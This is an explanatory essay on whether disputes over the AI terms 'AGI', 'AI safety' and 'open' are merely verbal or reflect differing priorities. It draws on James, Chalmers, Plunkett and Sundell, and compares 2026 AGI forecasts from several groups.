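# Disputes over the words "AGI", "safety" and "open" in AI: are they merely verbal, or disagreements about priorities?

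## What people argue about when they argue over AI terms

Several of the most common words in discussions of artificial intelligence have no agreed meaning. "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, means AI of broadly human-level ability, but researchers and companies set the threshold in very different places. People also disagree about what work counts as "AI safety". Calling a model "open" can mean that the public may download it, or it can mean much more. So people argue over whether a word applies to a given system, project or release, often even after they have agreed on everything else. Philosophers have studied such arguments for more than a century, mostly with examples from outside AI, and they disagree on what the arguments are about and whether they are worth having.

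### Three exchanges

Two people can agree about what an AI model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. Suppose they are discussing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, and both have read ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They know that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and 99.9% when the testing software let it carry its earlier reasoning forward. They also know that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and they agree about which paid jobs it can do and how fast it picks up a new one. One calls Astra AGI, using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans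 at most economically valuable work". The other says Astra isn't AGI, using ARC Prize's definition of a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model could meet OpenAI's standard and miss ARC Prize's if, for instance, it did most paid work well but only after training on far more examples than any person needs.

Suppose a team tests a hiring program, finds that it marks down women, and corrects it. Two people agree about what the team did and that it was worth doing, but disagree about whether it was AI safety work. One uses "AI safety" for work that reduces any harm AI systems do to people, including biased hiring. The other reserves the term for work to prevent catastrophes, above all the loss of human control over very capable systems.

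In the last exchange, a company posts a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on the internet but withholds the training data and code. Anyone with enough hardware can now download and run the model, so one speaker calls it open. The other says it would be open only if outsiders also got what they need to study how it was made and to rebuild it.

The exchanges about safety and openness are fictional, but the one about AGI has a close counterpart in the news. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had written "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize, whose games GPT-6 Astra had just nearly finished, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Marcus (2026),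 in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but denied that it proved AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a scholarly body that runs a conference and a journal on the subject, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

Unlike the people in the invented case, those in this real dispute did not agree on all the facts. Marcus expected Astra to run into trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Tests can confirm or refute both predictions. The 2023 argument over GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model in which Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI, may be closer to the invented case. According to Aguilera Briones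 (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the parties largely agreed on what GPT-4 did but disagreed over whether it counted as general intelligence. The essay makes this point only in passing and says little about what each critic believed. Still, it raises the question of what two people are arguing about if they know the same things about a system.

### The squirrel

The standard example comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture by the American philosopher William James, printed in 1907. James came back from a walk to find his camping party in a heated argument about a squirrel. They had imagined it clinging to one side of a tree trunk while a man on the opposite side tried to see it. The man moves quickly round the tree, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The party disagreed about whether the man, who goes round the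 tree, also goes round the squirrel. They were evenly split, and each side wanted James to give it a majority.

James answered that it depended on what they meant by "going round". If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to its east, south and west, and then back to the north, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly turned towards him throughout. James told the campers that once they had drawn this distinction there was nothing left to dispute. Most accepted this, though one or two of the more heated called it a shuffling evasion.

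In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) distinguish disagreements from disputes. A disagreement is a conflict between what two parties accept. A dispute is an exchange that looks like a disagreement, whether or not it expresses one. Either can occur without the other. David Lewis and Hegel, for example, disagree about philosophical method, but they lived more than a century apart and never had a dispute. Plunkett and Sundell count conflicts between plans, desires and preferences as disagreements too, not only conflicts about what is true. Two people who share every belief about a hiring program can therefore still disagree if one wants the next grant to go to work on bias and the other wants it to go elsewhere.

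The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. They were having a verbal dispute, one that arises wholly because the parties differ over what a word means. This definition follows Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, who adds that many arguments are only partly verbal. Somebody is in a partly verbal dispute with Brockman if they deny that Astra is AGI partly because they use a stricter definition and partly because they have a lower opinion of what Astra can do outside the laboratory. On the public record, that describes Walsh and Marcus fairly well.

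A merely verbal dispute is a verbal dispute in which how people use the word has no important consequences. (Some philosophers use the phrase for any dispute that is wholly verbal.) The squirrel argument is merely verbal because no camper stood to gain or lose anything by the answer. But suppose two of them had bet a month's wages on whether the man would go round the squirrel. The facts about the squirrel would be the same and the argument would be just as verbal, but somebody would have to settle what "go round" meant in the bet. Chalmers makes the same point with questions about what counts as "murder" or "marriage", where the answer may be verbal in some sense and may also change people's lives, and with words such as "torture" and "terrorism", which affect how the public regards an act. Contracts are another of his examples. In AI, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed agreements in which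 commercial rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

Calling a dispute verbal, then, describes where it comes from. Whether it is also trivial depends on what people and institutions do once the word applies. James said that whenever a dispute is serious, we should be able to show some practical difference that follows from one side's being right. He meant this rule of thumb for metaphysical questions, such as whether the world is one or many, but it carries over easily to a word in a statute or a funding call.

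Chalmers also points out that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute or a substantive one, depending on who is arguing and what they already agree about. "The man goes round the squirrel" would start a factual argument between people who were unsure whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse. Similarly, two engineers who have both used the model Astra for a month may disagree only verbally about whether "Astra is AGI", while an engineer and someone who has only read the press release may disagree about the facts.

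### Facts, current meaning and proposed meaning

Two people who disagree over "AGI", "AI safety" or "open" may disagree about the facts, such as what the model can do, what the team worked on or which files the company released. They may disagree about what the word means now, among the people who use it or in the document that contains it, or about what it should mean. More testing helps with the facts. Evidence of current meaning comes from how people speak and write, and from any text with authority over the matter, such as a licence or a law. An argument about what a word should mean has to address what we want the word for and what will happen if we draw the line in one place rather than another.

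Someone who says "No, it isn't" may be reporting a benchmark result, correcting someone's use of a word, or asking for a better definition, and may not have worked out which.

The comments that Information Age collected on Astra can be sorted this way, though the commenters didn't do so themselves. Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old concerns the facts. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised questions of the other two kinds. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools. Those questions are about what an existing phrase means. She then asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. A survey of current usage could not answer that, because she understood the usage and was challenging it.

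"AGI" may not even have a single current meaning. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. One source of the confusion is that a system's generality is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models because people could ask them about almost anything, even though the models could barely stay coherent. He adds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness. Joscha Bach, an early figure in AGI research, would not call a system general if it has to take in the whole internet before it can reason. Someone who hears only "we have AGI" cannot tell which of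 these claims the speaker is making.

### Three positions

Here are three answers to the question of what remains once two speakers agree on the facts.

- Nothing remains, or only some clearer question, so that the dispute ends once the parties define the word or drop it. This is the dissolution view.
- A disagreement about usage remains: the parties know, or could easily find out, that they use the word differently, and each is pressing for a particular use.
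- A question of meaning remains, and one side has it right, because the word already means something and the other side is misapplying it.

William James thought that whether a man circling a tree also goes round the squirrel on it was a merely verbal dispute, because the answer depends on what "go round" means. Chalmers turned this idea into a test, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. Some writers on AGI also lean towards the verbal explanation. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that competing definitions of intelligence may answer different questions posed in the same word, in which case their defenders are talking past one another. Aguilera Briones says more bluntly that the three main attempts to measure AGI measure different quantities, although readers expect three estimates of the same one.

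The idea that people are pressing for a use of a word comes from Plunkett and Sundell, who call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. They were writing about moral and evaluative language, not AI. The people at James's camp don't seem to have been negotiating in this sense, perhaps because none of them had a reason to care how the others would use "round" the next day.

The heated campers who rejected James's distinction held an early version of the last position. They said they wanted no hairsplitting and meant "plain honest English 'round'". On their view, English had already settled the matter, and they only had to find out how. They may have been wrong about "round", but the thought is not silly. Chalmers describes a version of the case in which both parties intend to use "go round" as their community does, and the community uses it in only one way. One camper is then correct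 and the other mistaken. Chalmers still classes the dispute as verbal, because it arises entirely from a false belief about a word, and he finds it just as pointless as the original. In *Value Disagreement and Two Aspects of Meaning*, Rast objects directly to the talk of negotiation. Rast argues that disputes about values are often ordinary disputes about what evaluative words mean, and that the parties are not bargaining over those meanings.

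Each of these positions can be true of a different argument. Someone might hold that the argument over "AGI" is merely verbal, that the one over "AI safety" is about how the term should be used, and that people who call downloadable weights "open source" are mistaken.

### What "about priorities" adds

People who think a disagreement about usage remains sometimes go further and say it is about priorities, meaning which aims each party would pursue first and which harms it would prevent first. On this view, a speaker who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophes does so because they rank catastrophes first, and a speaker who also includes biased hiring ranks present harms higher than the first speaker does.

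Some of what people say about AGI supports the claim. Johnson objected that OpenAI's charter definition puts economic productivity ahead of care, responsibility and ethical judgement. Although *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* talks of different questions, it treats the conflict over intelligence as more than semantic, and traces it to a tension between building a high-performance tool and trying to understand and recreate the human mind. Aguilera Briones argues that rival definitions of AGI carry different commitments about what is worth achieving, so more evidence about capabilities may not reconcile them.

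People can disagree about how to use a term even when they share the same priorities. Suppose two researchers both think preventing catastrophe matters most. One wants to use "AI safety" broadly, hoping to attract allies and money, while the other fears that a broad use will divide attention among too many problems. Because they differ only about how to reach the same goal, evidence about how funders and legislators use the phrase might resolve their disagreement, though it would help much less if their goals differed.

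Self-interest can also drive disputes over terms. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that AGI was little more than "a very good marketing slogan", and by 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it an irrelevant marketing term. A company that wants the label because it attracts investors is acting on a priority, but its dispute with a critic may have little to do with which problems in AI deserve attention first. A claim that a dispute over a word is really about priorities therefore needs evidence that the parties rank aims or harms differently, and that this difference is why they want the word used differently.

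## The view that definitions dissolve the dispute

Someone can hold the dissolution view without thinking that every argument over "AGI" is empty. Chalmers compares the diagnosis of verbal disputes to a universal acid, because it either dissolves a disagreement or reduces it to a more basic one. He had philosophical disputes in mind, such as the one over free will, and does not discuss AGI. But his method works on any disputed word, and it improves on the usual advice to define your terms.

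Defining terms is harder than it sounds, because people can use a word competently for years without being able to say what it means. Chalmers takes an example from *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator, Ishmael, insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows Linnaeus's reasons for denying it. Ishmael and Linnaeus could agree about the whale's shape, lungs and warm blood, and their dispute would still be verbal even if neither could define "fish". Many people who argue about AGI probably also have a feel for the word and a few favourite cases, but no threshold for what counts as AGI.

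### Banning the word

In the method of elimination, the parties give sentences instead of definitions. If they dispute the sentence "Astra is AGI", for example, the method works as follows.

1. Ban the disputed word, along with obvious synonyms such as "human-level AI".
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. This new disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute.
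3. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless the language has simply run out of words.

Roughly, the new sentence counts as part of the dispute if settling it would also settle the original question, at least among reasonable people. It doesn't have to be a translation of the old sentence. For example, two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. If they disagree instead about whether Pluto is a planet, they will struggle to find a comparable disagreement once they give up the word "planet".

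The new sentence may contain another doubtful word. If so, the parties ban that word too and try again. If they agree on every relevant sentence, they can drop the matter or discuss the word for its own sake. Chalmers offers this as a rule of thumb rather than a mechanical procedure, because somebody still has to judge whether the new disagreement is verbal. Finding no disagreement is also weak evidence that none exists unless the search was thorough, since the parties may have missed the right sentence.

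Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, had already recommended much the same thing in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When they can't use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, Barry says that it causes no experience of hearing, and they no longer disagree. In another example, banning the word exposes a disagreement. Albert and Barry both call Socrates "human", but Albert means that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock, and Barry means that he won't. The shared word could keep them from noticing that they expect different things to happen.

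Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI. He guessed that if a group of futurists were asked whether we would have artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using words like "computers" or "think", they might turn out to disagree badly, so banning words can reveal a disagreement as well as remove one.

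The two speakers who agreed on everything about GPT-6 Astra except whether to call it AGI would have nothing left to disagree about if they couldn't use the word, so by this test their dispute is wholly verbal. By contrast, Toby Walsh's prediction about the eight-year-old doesn't contain the word "AGI", and someone who accepts Brockman's talk of an AGI era could still bet against it.

### A separate word for each meaning

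Chalmers has a shortcut for disputes over questions of the form "What is X?", which he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of your choices. They ban the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. They may then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a clearer question. But if they agree that freedom₁ brings a weaker kind of responsibility and that freedom₂ would be worth having if we could get it, their dispute was probably only about the word.

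One can do the same with AGI, though Chalmers doesn't. A system is AGI₁ if it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work, and AGI₂ if it meets ARC Prize's, which concerns how efficiently a system picks up new skills. "Astra is AGI₁" and "Astra is not AGI₂" can both be true. The speakers may still disagree about whether a system that is AGI₁ but not AGI₂ would fail whenever its job changed. That disagreement is about how such systems behave, and an employer could find out who is right.

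The subscripts mark real differences if Aguilera Briones is right that the main attempts to measure AGI measure different things. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. A proposal with 33 authors uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to assess whether a system has the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, argues for measuring how efficiently a system learns to do something new rather than how well it performs. A system can therefore score high on one measure and low on another without contradiction.

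Aguilera Briones then takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against each family of definitions. The definitions based on performance support it, but the psychological ones, those based on learning efficiency, and those that reserve the label for a higher level of ability do not. The economic definitions can't settle it without evidence that AI is replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on Chollet's private test set reached 24%. The results may well differ for a newer model like Astra, but the argument that the definitions measure different things doesn't depend on those results.

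Yudkowsky would be wary of the subscripts, because he warns against inventing a new word to replace the banned one. He tells people to describe what they would observe and how the thing works inside. He has a point, because a headline can easily drop a subscript that a technical report used. Labels such as "open weights", which some people use alongside "open source", apply Chalmers's idea in ordinary English and may be less likely to be dropped.

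Some people will object that they still disagree about whether AGI₁ or AGI₂ is really AGI. Chalmers finds it hard to see what this disagreement could be about. If it is about how people use the word, linguists can study that. If it is about which concept people have in mind, psychologists can. Neither finding would add to what we know about the systems. Even if people had bet money on the squirrel, they could decide who wins just by settling how to use "go round". Chalmers contrasts this with a pointless dispute about the exact position of a particle, which might come to matter if an asteroid's path depended on it. Settling how to use the word "position" would not tell anyone whether the asteroid was going to hit.

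### What Chalmers sets aside

The test would be too easy to pass if any leftover disagreement counted. People who argue about Pluto may also disagree about whether astronomers should use their terms in whatever way is most useful to science, or about whether we should respect tradition. Both disagreements can be stated without the word "planet", and settling either might settle the argument about Pluto, but only by getting the parties to agree on how to use the word. Chalmers stipulates that a leftover disagreement does not count as part of the original dispute if it bears on that dispute only by way of how the word should be used. He calls such a connection "metalinguistically mediated".

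This matters for a term like "AI safety". Suppose the two people who argued over the hiring program stop using the term and find that they want the next grant to go to different kinds of work. Suppose also that this is why they use "AI safety" differently, and that their different uses are why they argue about the hiring program. Their disagreement about the grant then bears on that argument only through the word, so the argument is still verbal by Chalmers's stipulation. But the disagreement about the grant is still real, and it matters to the people who applied.

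Chalmers grants that verbal disputes can matter, as they do in law, in contracts and with loaded words such as "torture". One of his examples is the Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays for an argument and complains that he is getting mere contradiction. The customer and the man he paid may disagree only about what counts as an argument, but they have to settle that to know whether the customer got what he paid for.

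Chalmers also discusses what our words ought to mean, a question he calls, after Charles Peirce, the ethics of terminology. People with perfect minds might not care which word went with which concept, but for the rest of us, the accepted meaning of an important word affects which questions we raise easily and which associations come to mind. Chalmers thinks the argument about Pluto is best understood as an argument about whether "planet" should include it, given the word's role in science and culture, and he calls such questions substantive. So he could accept the reply that a disagreement about usage is still a disagreement, while denying that it is a disagreement about Pluto. Using his test to dismiss an argument over a word in a contract ignores his view that questions about what a word should mean can be substantive.

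The remaining exception arises when a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If a language's only predicate is "tall" and that word is banned, two people may still disagree about someone's height, but they can't say so. Chalmers thinks this rarely happens in English, and only with very basic concepts. For example, two people might agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, but disagree about whether it is conscious. If they ban "conscious", they can only use near-synonyms, such as whether the mouse has experiences. Chalmers holds that this is a bedrock dispute, a real disagreement that they can't put in more basic terms. He takes the same view of the moral "ought" but not of "car", because if two people agree on every other fact about a vehicle and still argue about whether it is a car, the argument is verbal.

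"AGI" looks much more like "car" than like "conscious". People who agree on what a system can do, how it learns and what it costs to run can say a great deal about it without using the word. The exception would apply to anyone who thinks a system must be conscious to count as AGI. It might also apply to an argument over "AI safety" that came down to which harms we ought to prevent first, because "ought" may be one of the words that can't be defined in simpler terms.

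### Two forecasters fifteen years apart

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive suit the method well, because a forecaster who gives a date must expect something to happen by then. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth says there is an even chance of AGI by the end of 2031, and Dan says the same of 2046. A colleague bans the word and asks them about two defined events. In the desk-job event, a company sells an AI that can replace a typical employee in at least half of all jobs done at a computer. In the top-expert event, an AI outperforms the best human experts in every science. Ruth has been using "AGI" for the desk-job event and Dan for the top-expert event.

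| Result (invented numbers) | Defined event | Ruth | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | Desk-job event by end of 2031 | 50% | 48% |
| The gap closes | Top-expert event by end of 2046 | 52% | 50% |
| The gap stays | Desk-job event by end of 2031 | 50% | 10% |
| The gap stays | Top-expert event by end of 2046 | 90% | 50% |

If the gap closes, Ruth and Dan had expected much the same future but used the word for different parts of it, and they could plan a budget together. If the gap remains, they also expect different futures, so their dispute was only partly verbal.

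In the case where the gap stays, the definitions still explain part of the fifteen years. Suppose Ruth gives even odds of the top-expert event by 2034 and Dan gives even odds of the desk-job event by 2040. If Ruth adopted Dan's definition, her date for AGI would move from 2031 to 2034, twelve years before his. If Dan adopted Ruth's instead, his would move from 2046 to 2040, nine years after hers. The definitions therefore account for three or six years of the gap, depending on who switches. The two figures differ because Ruth expects it to take three years to get from the desk-job event to the top-expert event, and Dan expects it to take six. That is a disagreement about AI, and they couldn't have seen it while each gave only one date for AGI.

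### Two forecasts from 2026

Two published forecasts show a bigger gap. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, brought its dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update gives dates for two milestones instead of "AGI". A Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived when, roughly, a company would rather keep only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

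The other forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted between April 20 and May 11. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. The superforecasters on the panel, people with a strong forecasting record, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

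If a newspaper reported that one group expects AGI in 2027 and another in 2050, most of the difference could be verbal, because "2027" might refer to the Superhuman AI Researcher. An AI that takes over research at an AI company doesn't have to be good at law or accountancy, let alone beat nine-tenths of the professionals in every office occupation. Someone could consistently expect the research milestone in 2027 and the panel's AGI in 2050, but only if they believed that automated researchers would need more than twenty years to produce the remaining abilities. The AI Futures Project's forecasters plainly do not believe this.

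Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a fairer comparison, and the definitions explain much less of the gap between forecasts here. Its performance standard is higher than the panel's, because a system that beats the top experts at virtually everything should also beat the 90th percentile at nine tasks in ten. If the two groups had the same expectations, the AI Futures Project's milestone should come later than the panel's, not decades earlier. Multiplying the panel's median figures gives a rough 20% chance of its AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of reaching their harder milestone by a date more than a decade before that.

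The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, and these could account for some of the gap. A company might keep a system to itself, or the system might at first exceed the cost limit. A majority of the panel must also agree that the standard has been met, so a forecaster has to allow for members who are slow or unwilling to agree. And someone who expects governments to halt AI development might accept the AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes no such slowdown, but still give a much later date. Delays in sales, pricing and panel votes might add a few years. They seem unlikely to add twenty, though a long enough government pause could. To measure the effect properly, each group would have to answer the other's question, as Ruth and Dan did.

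Between the two forecasts, in November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues say this was the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Before the estimate, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. They changed the date because of new evidence about the same milestone, so the change was not verbal.

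People who adopt the AI Futures Project's milestones still disagree with it about when they will be reached. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI and thinks it unlikely by the end of that year. According to Tadepalli, disagreements about superintelligence are mostly about the step from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do everything else. Those who expect this step to take a long time often argue that companies will struggle to collect training data in other fields, and METR's findings about research at Anthropic aren't evidence on that question. Ruth and Dan have the same sort of disagreement about how far apart their two events are.

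Tadepalli also questions how much AI is speeding up research now. On a model that Tadepalli borrows, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers something similar, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. People can dispute the borrowed model or the survey without first agreeing on what "AGI" means.

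Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is a similar case. It uses Anthropic's phrase "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", spells out what that would involve, and gives it around a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, whereas Anthropic officially predicted that it would. Defining the term made the disagreement easier to see but did not reduce it.

### Milestones in place of "AGI"

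Forecasters now often do what Yudkowsky recommended and name the event they expect. Mowshowitz complains that people use AI "timelines" to mean different things, and lists six. They include the time until an AI has particular capabilities, the time until AI has taken over AI research, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people could give the same number of years for different items and mistakenly think they agree.

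Some milestones describe what a company would choose. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Others are measurements, such as METR's time horizon, which is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the software tasks a model completes at a given success rate.

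Forecasters can check predictions of measurements fairly soon. In the survey that produced the date of 2050 for AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the experts' forecast had nearly come true with more than seven months to go. Forecasters have no comparable check on a prediction that most of a panel will recognise AGI by 2050.

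But a measurable milestone may not measure what people wanted to know. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They have since added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Two forecasters could agree on every past and future time horizon and still disagree about when a company could do without its engineers.

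The wording of a milestone can also cause the same kind of verbal dispute. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main definition. A reader commenting on one of the AI Futures Project's posts called layoffs a terrible test of whether AI can replace programmers, because labour laws affect who gets fired, and suggested comparing what companies spend on AI with what they spend on salaries. Another reader objected to the project's description of AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, because it didn't define "virtually". Under Chalmers's method, forecasters who disagreed about "virtually" would have to ban that word too and say which tasks an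 AI could fail and still count as AGI.

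## The view that the parties are negotiating how to use the word

Forecasters can replace "AGI" with a milestone because they mainly want to know what will happen and when. Someone who wants the public, a funder or a regulator to treat a model as AGI has less reason to give up the word, because those audiences respond to it. Plunkett and Sundell explain how an argument over the word in such a setting can express a real disagreement, even if the speakers mean different things by it and neither says anything false.

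In their 2013 paper, Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word. They reject an inference that the philosopher R. M. Hare drew from the story of a missionary on an island of cannibals. Everyone in the story uses "good" to praise people, but the missionary praises the meek and the cannibals praise those who collect the most scalps. Hare concluded that because the two sides plainly disagree, they must mean the same thing by "good". One could similarly reason that because Brockman and Marcus disagree about whether AGI has arrived, they must share a concept of AGI, and one of them must be misapplying it. If Plunkett and Sundell are right, the disagreement doesn't show that Brockman and Marcus share a concept.

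### How two true statements can conflict

They start from a principle called "Disagreement Requires Conflict in Content". If two people disagree, nobody could rationally meet the demands of both what one accepts and what the other accepts. The principle leaves open how people express what they accept, so they can disagree without uttering contradictory sentences.

Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another replies, "No, it has two." On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", and listeners infer that the speaker means no more than one. Helium has two protons, so both sentences are literally true. The speakers still disagree, because the first wrongly believes there is exactly one. The example shows that people can disagree through what they communicate even when their sentences are compatible, but it isn't yet a dispute about a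 word, because both speakers use all their words in the same sense.

Plunkett and Sundell take an example about word use from the linguist Chris Barker. You are at a party in a foreign country, with the physicist Richard Feynman standing in plain view, and you ask what counts as tall there. Your host answers that around here, Feynman is tall. You can already see how tall he is, so you learn only that the local standard for "tall" is no higher than Feynman's height. This is a metalinguistic usage, because your host uses the word "tall", without mentioning it as a word, to tell you how people there use it. If another guest objects that Feynman isn't tall, the two disagree about the local standard, and one of them is probably wrong.

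Oscar and Callie are cooking for the same party. They have both tasted the chili and agree about its taste, but Oscar says that it's spicy and Callie says that it's not. Unlike the host, they don't seem to be reporting a standard that already exists. The chili is above Oscar's threshold for "spicy" and below Callie's, so both of them say something true. But Oscar accepts that the two of them should use "spicy" so that it covers this chili, and Callie accepts that they should not. They can't follow both policies, so they disagree. They would have the same disagreement if they stated these policies explicitly. It matters to them because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone in the kitchen agrees that a dish is spicy.

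Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The guests at the party were describing a standard, whereas the cooks are trying to set one.

People can negotiate over words that seem to have a fixed meaning, as well as over words like "spicy", "cold" or "rich", whose threshold shifts from one occasion to the next. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a heated argument on sports radio about whether a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century should include the racehorse Secretariat. In a simplified version, one speaker says that Secretariat is an athlete and the other says that he isn't. Both know how fast he ran and what he won. One regularly applies "athlete" to animals, and the other never does, even when they know all the facts. Plunkett and Sundell take this pattern as evidence, though not proof, that the speakers mean different things by the word. If they do,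 then each again says something true, and they disagree about which meaning suits the conversation.

Disputes over "AGI" can resemble either case. Two people who accept the definition in OpenAI's charter might argue about whether "most" means 51% or 95% of the economically valuable work at which AGI must outperform humans, much as Oscar and Callie argue about a threshold. Someone who thinks AGI has nothing to do with economic value wants the word to have a different meaning, like the radio speaker who rules out horses.

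The argument over "torture" has higher stakes. In a policy debate, one person says waterboarding is torture and another says it isn't. The first follows the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The second follows a definition the US Justice Department used to apply, which requires pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Each may be right by their own definition. After comparing definitions, they still have to decide which is better for discussing the treatment of prisoners, and that isn't trivial.

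Plunkett and Sundell say little about how a listener who hears "waterboarding isn't torture" works out the speaker's view of how people should use "torture". Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, suggests that when someone who knows all the facts says "Pluto is a planet", they reveal how they intend to use "planet". Listeners normally assume that people intend to talk in the way they think they should, so they infer that the speaker thinks "planet" should cover Pluto.

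People don't always use a word the way they think it should be used. Kocurek imagines someone who admits that society would be better off with the astronomers' definition but keeps calling Pluto a planet out of nostalgia. Similarly, an employee might call a model AGI only because everyone else at the company does. The employee's usage would clash with a critic's, but the two might agree about how people should use the term, and then they wouldn't be negotiating.

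### Why people hold on to a word

People often treat a thing differently once it has a certain label, however they define the label. This is the word's functional role. We tend to admire those we call athletes, and sometimes pay them well, though neither admiration nor money is part of what "athlete" means. Kocurek gives an example from tax law. New York charges a sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches, and a state tax bulletin lists burritos as sandwiches. Two legislators deciding whether to revise the law could know exactly what goes into a burrito and still have good reason to argue about whether it's a sandwich.

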